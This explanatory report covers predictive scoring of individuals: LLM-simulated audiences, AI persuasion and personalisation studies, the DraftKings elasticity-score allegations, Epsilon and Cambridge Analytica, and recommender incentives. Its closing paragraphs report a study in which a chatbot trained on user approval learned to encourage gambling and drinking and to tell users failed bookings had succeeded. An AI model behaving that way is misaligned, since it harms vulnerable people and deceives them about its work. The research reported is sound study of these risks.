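Gender, ethnicity and party are crude categories, and people's responses may differ more in ways that cut across them. But finding such patterns takes an experiment like the New York financial aid trials, which is much more work than giving a model a list of demographic traits.

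Bickley mentions that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. But a model could predict the average effect fairly well within every group and still fail to identify which group will respond most, because the gaps between groups are smaller than its errors.

Other experiments show a similar weakness. *The AI interviewer* describes an attempt to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The attempt reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction occurs when the effect of one thing depends on another, such as when a warning works only on people who have already met a scammer. Many interactions in psychology experiments are between two treatments and don't involve demographics, so the weakness may extend beyond predicting who responds.

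Language models sometimes rely on stereotypes to predict how people will behave. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict who would get vaccinated in trials in Ghana and Sweden. Three of the four open-weight models they tried predicted that vaccination would rise steeply with income, education and altruism, but the real participants showed little sign of this.

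### Does personalising a message help?

Some researchers have tested personalisation by giving a language model information about the person it is trying to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest of these tests. Its three experiments used 19 language models and collected 76,977 responses from British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed the issue with a model that tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again.

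The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They told some models what the person thought at the start and why. They trained others on past conversations that included the participants' opinions and nine other details, such as age and political party. They also used the same information to help choose between possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

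Better messages made a much bigger difference. Telling the models to use facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This method added 2.3 points for two open-weight models. The smaller one rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of the far larger GPT-4o. The gain for leading commercial models was only about 0.6 points. Where these techniques made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

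The experiment is strong evidence that knowing a few facts about a person adds little to political persuasion, but weaker evidence about how much a persuader would gain from reading months of Joan's messages. It also measured only the value of knowing things in advance, because every chatbot could adapt to what the person said during the conversation. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, and some of that advantage may come from answering the person's own objections. If so, the model personalises its arguments to some extent even when it starts with no information about the person.

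A smaller experiment, reported in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi et al., 2024), gave a more alarming result. Participants debated either another person or GPT-4 live, and some opponents could see anonymised personal information about the participant. Participants whose GPT-4 opponent had this information had about 82% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than those who debated a human. If 30% of people moved towards a human opponent, about 44% would move towards GPT-4 with this information.

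However, that comparison changes both the information and the kind of opponent. GPT-4 without the information also did better than humans, although by a smaller amount that could easily have been chance. The value of personalisation is the difference between GPT-4's results with and without the information, and this experiment is too small to measure that precisely. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate deserves more weight because they compared personalised and unpersonalised models directly, with far more people. The two results may also both be right, if personal details help more in a structured debate than in a loose conversation about politics.

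The best evidence in favour of targeting comes from campaign advertising. Microtargeting means using personal data to choose a different message for each person or small group. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) showed American policy advertisements to test audiences and used the results to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. When all the advertisements were about the same policy, this strategy beat the alternatives by 70% or more on average. But the advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies they studied, and it was smaller when they used the method to choose which policy to talk about. Targeting on more than one personal characteristic gave no further benefit.

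The 70% gain is consistent with the 0.43-point figure because it is a proportion of a small effect. If an untargeted advertisement moves people by 2 points, one that works 70% better moves them by 3.4. A campaign would welcome that improvement, but it would need real people's reactions to the advertisements before it could target anyone, whereas GPT-4's rankings needed none. A single characteristic was enough for targeting, so the campaign would have little reason to build a detailed profile of each voter.

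Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans across seven studies with 17,422 participants. The meta-analysis provides very little evidence about microtargeting, because only one of the studies, the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, used personalisation. Many of the estimates also come from GPT-3 and its immediate successors, and newer models are more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models released in 2025 outperformed real campaign advertisements, with Claude Sonnet 4 having the largest effect of the four it compared.

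These results suggest that someone trying to defraud Joan would do best to put most of their effort into writing a script that works well on people in general. It will probably work about as well on her as one based on her age, sex and politics. Still, a language model can tailor a message at almost no extra cost, so even a gain of half a point could be worthwhile across a million messages.

### Where simulated audiences go wrong

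Most of GPT-4's success was in predicting survey answers. Joan's bank cares about what people do, which simulated audiences predict less reliably. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested three inexpensive models on an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of several messages about climate change or no message. The models predicted individual answers almost as accurately as simple regressions fitted to human data, with average errors of 24 to 26 points compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error.

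The largest errors were in predicting actions. The correlation between believing in climate change and doing something about it was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 among people simulated by GPT-4o-mini, so the model greatly overestimated how consistently people act on their beliefs. A bank that made the same mistake might choose the warning Joan finds most convincing without getting her to hang up.

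Li and Ji chose the instructions that led the simulated people to best reproduce individual answers, as a careful user without experimental results would probably do. This made the estimated effects worse in eight of nine cases. A simulated customer can therefore sound very much like Joan and still be a bad guide to how she would react to a warning.

Batistoni and colleagues studied trials that measured actual vaccinations, using official records. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised the vaccination rate by 4.7 points among the participants they set aside for testing. After training on related trials and surveys, four open-weight models predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o predicted 4.2 points, which matches the published result, but its training data may have included that result.

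Batistoni and colleagues then trained the open-weight models on data from a fifth of each trial's participants. The new estimates were much closer to the truth, but not detectably better than simply assuming that no treatment would have any effect. The models may still have learned something, because the true effects were too small and uncertain for the test to detect modest skill.

The trained models did become better at predicting which Swedes would get vaccinated, reducing the error by 15% to 17% compared with guessing the average rate for everyone. The Swedish questionnaire had asked about attitudes to vaccines, and a simple regression on four of those questions did just as well. In Ghana, where the models had mainly demographic details, they showed almost no skill at predicting who would get vaccinated. Even in Sweden, they could identify likely vaccinators and still underestimate the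 payment's effect. The first prediction is a risk score and the second an uplift score, and a model that does well on one can easily give its users false confidence about the other.

Models look more accurate on field experiments, which test people in their normal surroundings. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) covered 276 of them in economics, and *The AI interviewer* gives its accuracy as about 78%. Predictions were less reliable for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. An overall accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a replication of 156 experiments in which models found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where real people had shown none. A model that errs in this way will seldom predict that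 all ten of the bank's warnings are useless.

Predictions can fail completely in new situations. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (2026) examined models that predict behaviour from written descriptions of a task. These models often relied on accidental patterns in their training data, and under new experimental conditions their predictions sometimes reversed the true relationship. The usual checks missed this because they used conditions similar to those in the training data. Such models are poorly suited to fraud, since scammers change their stories when the old ones stop working.

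Hullman and colleagues argue that this problem undermines the most common way of validating simulations. Researchers typically show that a model matches people on questions with known answers, then trust it on related questions. But a model that passes this test can still be systematically wrong on the related questions. Hullman and colleagues consider simulations useful for deciding which ideas to test on people, but prefer statistical calibration when researchers need a reliable estimate.

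Calibration uses a small number of real people to measure the model's error. Suppose a model predicts that 30% of 10,000 customers would hang up after reading a warning. The bank tests the warning on 500 randomly chosen customers, for whom the model predicted 32%, and finds that only 25% hang up. The prediction for this group was 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 23%. The correction removes the bias even if the model is bad, but a bad model adds little to an estimate based on the 500 people alone. In the Swedish trial, the best simulations improved precision as much as adding 15% more participants would have, or about 250 people on top of 1,657.

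These objections matter most to someone who needs the right answer before acting, such as a scientist or a health ministry, and less to anyone who can test messages cheaply on real people. A fraudster can ask a model to rank 50 scripts, try the top five on a few hundred people each and keep the one that brings in the most money. The model's shortlist only has to be better than a random one. Joan's bank can test its warnings the same way, but it has to accept that customers who get the worse ones will be less protected during the test.

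### Training on individual answers

The most obvious way to improve forecasts for individuals is to train a model on individual responses from past experiments. For this purpose, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, built SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 Americans in 210 experiments. Each record gives a person's demographic details, the message or situation they saw, the question they were asked and their answer. The researchers trained two open-weight models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

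Training helped the models reproduce the spread of answers in a group. The better one, based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, came 26% closer to the real distributions than before training, and 13% closer than GPT-4o. But training made it worse at predicting individuals. Its accuracy, measured by how close its guesses came to people's real answers, fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. Random guessing would score 61.2%.

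This happens because predicting each person's answer conflicts with reproducing the group's distribution of answers. If half of a group answers 2 and the other half answers 6, a model that always guesses 4 is off by 2 points for everyone. A model that guesses 2 half the time and 6 half the time matches the group's distribution exactly, but it is off by 4 points whenever it gives someone the wrong answer. To predict individuals better, Kolluri and colleagues used a different training method that showed the model pairs of answers and taught it to prefer the one that matched the person and situation. This raised accuracy by about one percentage point, to 74.0%.

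The records contain only demographic details, so richer information could improve the predictions, as interviews did for Park and colleagues' simulations of survey answers. But Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study finding that "digital twins", simulations of particular people, do not yet reproduce the views of the people they represent.

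Predicting how Joan would answer is also easier than predicting how far a message would shift her answer. The shift is usually only a few points, while an accuracy of 74% means that the average forecast misses by 26% of the scale. Some of that error would cancel out in an uplift score, because a model that overestimates Joan's trust in banks will do so with and without the message, but nobody can check how much of it cancels.

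Training helped most when it included data from the same experiment. Training one of the models on answers to some of an experiment's messages reduced its error in predicting the distribution of answers to the other messages by 71%, making its predictions about as close to the real answers as a second sample of people would have been. Training on answers from 10% of the participants raised accuracy for the remaining individuals from 71% to 75%. A bank, campaign or fraud ring that keeps records of how its own audience responded to earlier messages can therefore expect better forecasts than an outsider with only a general-purpose model and a list of names.

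## Cases where scores were used against the people scored

DraftKings, an American sports betting and online casino company, has records of what each customer bet and did after each offer, which make forecasts about those customers more accurate. On 19 September 2026, The New York Times reported that the company had used such records to predict which casino players would lose the most money if given a bonus. DraftKings denies that it targets customers unfairly.

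### How DraftKings scored its customers

The Times interviewed about 40 former employees and read internal research and messages, according to 方 (2026), in *運動博彩AI應用惹議 麻州監管機構啟動全面評估*. The central finding, according to Tupikova (2026), in *NYT*, is that DraftKings used a model from 2023 to rank its online casino customers by their expected losses for each bonus offered, then directed more bonuses to the people at the top of the ranking.

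According to the passage quoted in Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026), data scientists trained the model on past records, and an analyst named Jayden Butts tested it on real customers. Each week the model scored each customer on recent activity. Staff called the score "elasticity", economists' term for how strongly demand responds to a change in price. Butts described the core question as, "Is this person going to give us more than we're giving them?" If so, he said, "open the floodgates". Customers with below-average scores got fewer incentives.

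A real offer helps to show what such a score rewards. The Wall Street Journal's *A Psychiatrist Tried to Quit Gambling. Betting Apps Kept Her Hooked* (2025) describes how Kavita Fischer, who at times bet tens of thousands of dollars a spin, received offers from a VIP host, an employee who looks after customers who bet heavily. One offer gave her $30 in casino credits for every $1,000 she wagered on slot machines. Suppose the machines keep 5% of the money bet on them, on average, and the credits cost the casino their face value. Then:

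gain to the casino = extra money bet × 5% − cost of the credits

| | Bets without the offer | Bets with the offer | Extra expected losses | Cost of the credits | Gain to the casino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $300 | −$300 |
| Player B | $0 | $10,000 | $500 | $300 | $200 |

Player A gambles more heavily but would have bet the same amount without the offer. The offer makes money only from Player B, who would otherwise have stayed away. The elasticity score, as the former employees describe it, is therefore close to an uplift score. Someone who is trying to stop gambling but gives in when a bonus arrives can score very highly, even if the model contains no measure of addiction.

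Lori Kalani, the company's chief responsible gambling officer, told the Times that these tools are no different from those other companies use to attract customers. That is a fair description of the technique, since the New York colleges would have needed the same kind of calculation to decide which students to remind about financial aid. But a student who responds to a reminder gets money, while a casino player who responds to a bonus can expect to lose it. The odds in slots and blackjack favour the house, so a list of the players who will bet most in response to an offer will nearly match a list of those who will lose most.

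Kalani also said that customers who bet within their means are paying for entertainment. This is surely true of many customers, but it may be less true of those who score highest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 customers have a gambling problem, and 40 of those 50 are among the 100 highest scorers because they respond so strongly to bonuses. If the company sends bonuses only to those 100, 40% of the bonuses will go to people with a gambling problem, who make up 5% of customers. The company could still truthfully say that nobody told the model to look for them. Two other former employees told the Times that they had warned about exploiting problem gamblers, and that the company told them not to add protections.

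No published figure shows how accurate the elasticity score was. It may not have needed to be very accurate, because gambling companies earn so much of their money from so few people. At PointsBet, another betting company, VIP sports bettors were 0.5% of customers and brought in more than 70% of revenue in 2019 and 2020, according to internal documents reviewed by the Journal. On average, VIPs brought in more than 460 times as much per person as other customers. A company can find most of these people from their past spending. A model can also identify who will spend more if encouraged.

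### The model of gambling harm

A separate team at DraftKings used customer data to predict who might become a problem gambler. One member, Jake Shannin, told the Times that even simple rules identified customers who would later need help more accurately than guessing. The team was due to present its model to Kalani and other officials in early 2025, but the company cancelled the meeting on the day it was scheduled. Two former employees said the company had also shelved two other attempts to build a similar model.

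Kalani confirmed that the company's leaders had jointly decided against trying to predict which customers would develop a gambling problem. She told the Times that the approach "wasn't evidence-based" and that the existing system was better. That system had some human oversight. Chief executive Jason Robins told Fortune (2024) that a team contacts customers who seem to be betting for too long or spending a worrying amount.

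Kalani's objection has some merit. "Better than guessing" is a low standard, which an AUROC of 0.55 would meet. A harm model is also harder to check than a marketing model. DraftKings can measure how much more customers bet after a bonus, but it may never learn which of them ran up debts or whose marriages ended. If the company planned to close accounts based on the score, it would have good reason to demand strong evidence first.

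However, DraftKings could have used the score much more gently, by leaving high scorers out of the next round of bonuses. A wrongly flagged customer would lose only a bonus, so even a weak forecast could justify this. Fraudsters can likewise use an inaccurate list because they lose little when a name on it is wrong. DraftKings was apparently willing to let a model decide who should get more encouragement to gamble, but unwilling to use one to reduce that encouragement.

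DraftKings may also have had a legal reason to be wary of the model, although the former employees did not give this as the motive. A firm that predicts harm to a customer and keeps sending bonuses creates evidence against itself, as a bank does when it records a fraud alert and releases the payment anyway. By shelving the model, DraftKings withheld a forecast from the staff best placed to protect the customers it concerned, while continuing to use forecasts to sell to them.

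### ProPublica's test

*I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026), published a week after the Times report, described what happened when Jake Pearson, a reporter who normally bet about $40 for fun, imitated a compulsive gambler. He began to chase his losses with larger bets, a classic sign of problem gambling. About a week in, he lost $1,800 on basketball in one night. The next day DraftKings emailed to welcome him to its "VIP Showcase", a trial for its VIP programme.

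*Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings* (Pearson, 2026) describes a DraftKings customer who lost $10,000 in ten weeks. Half of his bets were on blackjack, including about 500 rounds in one weekend. The first message asking him to gamble responsibly was sent because the law required it, not because of how he was betting, and he dismissed it by clicking "I Understand". He kept getting promotions that encouraged him to bet, even after he turned on tools designed to slow him down.

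This was one account, and it does not show that a model selected Pearson. The Journal reports that betting companies assign VIP hosts according to how much people wager, so a simple rule based on spending could have led to the same invitation. The test is better evidence about the company's safeguards. The company had records of him doubling his bets after every loss, and it could have detected that pattern without machine learning.

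DraftKings says it already follows thresholds that New Jersey uses to identify customers at risk. *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction* (Pearson, 2026) reports that one of these is depositing more than $10,000 within a set period. A person who loses $10,000 gradually over ten weeks might never meet that threshold. A model that detected loss chasing could identify people whom a fixed threshold misses. This is an argument for the kind of forecast that the company shelved.

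### Lawsuits, regulators and the company's denial

People had made similar allegations for some time. In April 2025 the city of Baltimore sued DraftKings and its main rival, FanDuel, under its consumer protection law, alleging that they used customers' data to find people with gambling problems and ply them with promotions. Fischer has also sued DraftKings for negligence and for intentionally causing her emotional distress, alleging that it encouraged her to gamble when she had repeatedly shown signs of addiction, according to Front Office Sports' *Lawsuit Says DraftKings VIP Program ‘Preyed On’ Gambling Addicts*. Plaintiffs in a Pennsylvania suit covered by Front Office Sports allege that DraftKings and FanDuel use AI to turn each customer's betting history and app usage into personalised offers. In Britain, a recovering gambler sued Sky Betting over its profiling and marketing.

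The Times report led to a proposed class action, in which one customer asks to represent many. Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges* reports that the suit was filed in federal court in Massachusetts on 30 September 2026. The suit alleges that DraftKings uses AI to identify vulnerable gamblers who tend to lose and then entices them to bet more. *Bettor Sues DraftKings, Alleging Its AI Model Steered Promotions to Likely Losers* (Tupikova, 2026) describes the same accusation. These are allegations, and a judge would have to approve the class before the customer could represent anyone else.

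Regulators also responded quickly. On 24 September the Massachusetts Gaming Commission told its staff to question DraftKings and survey how every licensed operator uses AI (Tupikova, 2026, *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report*). Commissioner Paul Brodeur called the Times report disturbing, but pointed out that companies throughout retail use the same technology on customers. In October, Louisiana's gambling regulator put off renewing DraftKings' five-year licence and gave it a four-month permit while investigators looked into the reports. Ohio proposed limiting when betting apps can advertise to customers who have turned on responsible gaming tools.

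New York proposed two rules on how companies use forecasts about their customers. One would stop companies using AI to customise bonuses or wagers. The other would require them to identify customers at risk, using thresholds like New Jersey's, and to check in with them. A leading campaigner dismissed the rules as "the appearance of reform". But a ban on customised bonuses has a clear advantage over an AI model's refusal, because it would apply whatever software the company used.

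The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants to go further. Nishar (2026), in *DraftKings Is Using AI to Supercharge the Harms of Online Behavioral Advertising*, treats the case as one example of companies using data about people's behaviour to choose which advertisements to show them, and repeats the group's call to ban the practice. A ban would address Brodeur's point that gambling companies are not unusual, but it would also stop a lot of targeting that does little harm.

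In November DraftKings answered questions from three Democrats in Congress, including Senator Richard Blumenthal. *DraftKings Rejects VIP Targeting Claims in Congress Reply* (Mitic, 2026) reports that the company said its VIP programme does not target problem gamblers and described its safeguards, its checks on VIP hosts and its limits on the use of AI. *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that it also denied targeting people who are likely to lose, but withheld figures on losses and revenue. Without those figures, outsiders cannot check whether bonuses go disproportionately to the customers who lose most. The denial is also compatible with much of what the former employees say, if DraftKings means that it looks for customers who respond to offers and that their losses are only a consequence.

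FanDuel's answers to Congress left a similar gap. In August, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking whether the company ever aims VIP promotions at people who are on a losing streak or seem to be cutting back. FanDuel (2026) replied that its safety team watches for larger wagers, cancelled withdrawals and signs of distress in chat messages, and that it can respond with anything from advice to a permanent ban. It left five of the eight questions unanswered, including the one about losing streaks, according to Legal Sports Report's *Tonko Unhappy With FanDuel’s Response, Calls For Passage Of SAFE Bet Act*. A former employee later told CBS News that FanDuel used customer data to target people who were taking a break from gambling. Bonuses can have the highest uplift among these people, and the records a safety team would use to identify someone trying to stop could also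 help a marketing team choose whom to tempt back.

### Epsilon's lists

Epsilon is a much clearer case of exploitation. From 2008 to 2017, employees of the data broker sold lists to senders of fake prize letters. In January 2021 the U.S. Department of Justice announced that the company would pay $150 million, including $127.5 million to victims, to settle a criminal charge of conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge later if the company met certain conditions, such as preventing further sales of data to fraudsters.

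Epsilon's algorithms predicted who would respond to a mailing, which is useful to any honest business that sells by post. A model of this kind compares people who answered earlier mailings with people who did not, and scores each household by which group it resembles. The scores that help a clothing company find likely buyers also let a fraudster who bought them find people likely to be deceived by a fake prize letter, without a separate model of gullibility.

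The Justice Department did not say in its announcements how accurate the scores were, but we can roughly estimate how accurate they had to be from the money involved. The buyer who took $23.7 million from 218,000 people made about $109 from each victim. If each letter cost $1 to print and post, the scheme would break even if about 0.9% of recipients paid. If 0.5% of households chosen at random would pay, the fraudster would lose 46 cents per letter by mailing them. With a list on which 2% would pay, the fraudster would make a profit of $1.18 per letter, even though 98% of the people on it would not pay.

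Epsilon's employees kept selling to these clients after learning that the authorities had acted against others in the same business. Prosecutors later charged two of them, senior executive Robert Reger and sales manager David Lytle. A jury convicted both, and a judge sentenced them to prison.

Epsilon held the scores, so the fraudsters who sent the letters had to ask it for lists, and its sales staff could have refused. Withholding the lists could therefore have prevented some of these frauds, if the people in charge had wanted to do it. It might not have prevented them all, because a fraudster whom Epsilon turned away could have tried Macromark or KBM Group, two other list companies that prosecutors also brought cases against.

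### Cambridge Analytica's weaker predictions

Cambridge Analytica is probably the most famous case, but there is much less evidence that its predictions worked. The British political consultancy worked for Republican campaigns in the 2016 American election. Its executives told clients that it could use personality profiles to choose the right message for each voter.

The profiles came from Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University. In 2014 he used a quiz app to collect Facebook data from the people who installed it and from their friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. Some had also answered a personality questionnaire, so he could train a model to predict personality from their likes, as Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel had done, and apply it to everyone else in the data.

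The UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, searched Cambridge Analytica's offices in 2018 and reported the main findings to a parliamentary committee in October 2020. The company had built its models mostly with widely available tools. It advertised more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, which the Commissioner thought might be an exaggeration. Internal messages showed that some of its staff doubted the predictions and worried about its leaders' public claims. The Commissioner found that the company was not significantly involved in the Brexit referendum, beyond some early work with the UK Independence Party.

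The most important finding was that the models had some success with people whose data the company had used to train them but, in the Commissioner's judgment, were probably much less accurate for anyone new. This problem is common because, among thousands of likes, some will match personality in the training data purely by chance, and those matches won't hold for other people. A campaign needs predictions about new people, since it already has questionnaire answers from the people in the training data.

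Kogan later said that the scores were six times more likely to get all five of a person's traits wrong than to get all five right. This sounds damning, but it depends on what counts as right. If each prediction puts someone in the upper or lower half of the population, pure guessing would get all five wrong exactly as often as all five right, so the scores would be worse than useless. If each prediction puts someone in the top, middle or bottom third, guessing gives

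(2/3)⁵ ÷ (1/3)⁵ = 32

and a ratio of six would be better than chance. Kogan also had a reason to play down the scores, just as the company had a reason to talk them up. The Commissioner had access to the company's own files and is the better guide.

Even with accurate personality scores, the company would have needed to know which message works on which personality, and Tappin and colleagues' advertising experiments suggest that combining several personal characteristics to target messages adds little. The case is good evidence that a company can take people's data without their knowledge, which wronged them whether or not the scores worked. But it does little to show that personality forecasts can swing an election, and it would be a mistake to justify withholding them on that basis.

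### Where a refusal could have mattered

These exploiters all got their scores without having to overcome a system's refusal. DraftKings had its own customers, data and analysts. Cambridge Analytica bought profiles and built its own models. Epsilon's fraudulent clients were outsiders, but its salespeople were happy to sell to them. If Joan's name had been on one of these lists, a chatbot that refused to tell strangers how vulnerable she was would not have protected her.

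A general-purpose AI system might have a better chance to intervene earlier, while someone is building the model. Companies now give much of their programming to AI agents, so an analyst in Butts's position might ask one to write the code for an elasticity score. But the request would look entirely normal, because the analyst would be asking for the difference in expected revenue with and without an offer, as any shop might. An agent that refused to write such code would also refuse to help a college decide which students to remind about financial aid.

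The agent could learn more from the data than from the request. Cancelled withdrawals, self-imposed deposit limits and breaks from gambling can be signs that someone is trying to stop. If the code learns to send more bonuses to people who show these signs, the agent could point this out and offer to exclude those people. If the company then told it to leave them in, as the two former employees say they were told when they raised the problem, the agent would have good grounds to refuse. It would no longer be guessing about a stranger's motives, because the instruction would show that the company knew about the risk.

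Refusing would probably delay the project rather than stop it. DraftKings' staff built their model in 2023, when AI systems were far less useful for this work, and a company today could write the code by hand or use an open-weight model that complies. Replacing analysts with agents, even agents that refuse, would also leave fewer people who know enough to object. The public knows about the elasticity score because dozens of former employees talked to a newspaper. A refusal recorded in a log that only managers read might never reach a regulator.

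An AI system could make more difference if it wrote the offers itself. Fischer alleges in her lawsuit that she dropped hints about her addiction and the incentives kept coming. A language model doing a VIP host's job would see those hints before sending the next bonus and could decline to send it. It wouldn't need a forecast if the customer had said she has a problem. This would protect only the people who say something, and the casino could go back to human hosts.

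Refusal might also help against a small-time fraudster who has a stolen customer list and wants to know who on it would answer a prize letter. The fraudster has no data scientists and no record of past replies, so a language model's ranking might be the best available. But the fraudster can describe the letter as an ordinary prize draw, and the model has little way to detect the lie. Epsilon's sales staff were in a much better position to refuse, because they knew their clients and had heard about the arrests.

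## Recommender systems and chatbots that act on their own predictions

Epsilon's algorithms produced lists, and its staff decided whom to sell them to. Many AI systems work without that human step. The recommender behind Joan's video feed acts directly on its predictions of what she will watch. A chatbot can do something similar if it has learned in training which replies please which people. These systems have no request to refuse, because nobody asks them for a forecast about Joan.

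### How a recommender chooses

A typical recommender starts by gathering candidates, such as recent videos from accounts Joan follows. For each one, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely she is to respond in various ways. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter, now called X, predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The program multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds the results and puts the highest scores at the top:

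score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(watch to the end)

Suppose the weights are 1, 10 and 2, and the program is choosing between two videos for Joan.

| Video | P(like) | P(comment) | P(watch to the end) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to prune roses | 20% | 1% | 30% | 0.90 |
| Banks are about to seize your savings | 5% | 8% | 50% | 1.85 |

The program puts the scare story first, although Joan is four times as likely to like the roses. It then records what she does, and the company retrains the model on her behaviour and everyone else's, which improves the next round of predictions.

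No step in this cycle refers explicitly to fear, age or loneliness. Recommenders commonly represent each person as a long list of numbers, adjusted until they predict past behaviour well, and nobody labels what the numbers mean. Suppose the app shows 1,000 people a video about a secret investment, and 20 watch to the end. If 15 of those 20 also watch prize-draw videos late at night, retraining will link that habit to the investment video, and the app will show it to more people who share the habit. DraftKings built its elasticity score deliberately, but this app's engineers only wanted to know who would keep watching, and the app may now be picking out people who are easy to defraud.

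### What people engage with and what they want

The same process also finds people who love roses, which does them no harm. The harm it does depends partly on how far what people engage with differs from what they want to see. Milli and colleagues measured this gap in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. They collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in a mixed order.

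The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the algorithm's average tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Its political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents or allies, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Participants wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its political tweets less (0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the site for longer, so engagement was a tolerable guide to what people wanted in general but a poor one for political tweets.

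Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by whether that person wanted to see more like them. This reduced anger and hostility, but nearly all the reduction in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by what users say they want would fix some of the problem, but people can want things that are bad for them or for others.

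The audit measured average effects at one moment, in a group that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. It did not test whether the algorithm singled out vulnerable people. Lasting effects are also uncertain, since in a separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram, the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on political hostility over up to three months.

### How a system can gain by changing preferences

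A recommender can raise engagement by matching people's tastes or by changing those tastes into ones that are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that the incentive to change tastes is strongest when the system maximises engagement over a long period.

Suppose a varied feed earns 5 minutes of Joan's attention a day. A feed full of alarming news earns 3 minutes a day for two days, but then she develops a taste for it and watches 9 minutes a day. Over ten days, the totals are:

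varied feed: 10 × 5 = 50 minutes

alarming feed: 2 × 3 + 8 × 9 = 78 minutes

A recommender trained to maximise today's viewing will choose the varied feed, because 5 is more than 3. One trained to maximise the ten-day total will choose the alarming feed. Neither objective includes any reward for Joan keeping her original interests.

Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users. They trained the long-term recommender by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system's behaviour to increase a numerical reward. They then measured how engaging its choices were according to the users' preferences at the time, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if recommendations had been random.

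| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Short-term recommender | Long-term recommender | Long-term recommender with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its choices had no value when judged by the users' original tastes. When the researchers changed the reward to penalise shifts away from the other two sets of preferences, engagement fell by about 30% and the recommendations suited those preferences much better (last column).

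These numbers don't measure how often real platforms change people's tastes in this way. Carroll and colleagues deliberately made users with certain preferences more predictable, and therefore easier to engage, so that the incentive would show. The short-term recommender also shifted preferences in the same direction, though less, so training a system to optimize only for the next click would reduce the problem without removing it.

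To apply the penalty before releasing a recommender, a company has to predict how the recommender would change its users. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on past behaviour to make this prediction. A company that refused to forecast its influence on people would lose one of the few ways to limit that influence in advance.

### Chatbots trained to win approval

Developers often refine chatbots using ratings of their replies, some from paid reviewers and some from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns when it is rewarded for users' approval. They had a small safety-trained model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, talk to simulated users, played mostly by another copy of the same model. After each round, they treated the highest-rated sixteenth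 of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, retrained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process.

In one setting, users asked a chatbot for help with problems such as gambling, drinking or anger. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage the behavior. In another setting, users asked it to book flights or hotels with a tool that always failed, and it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

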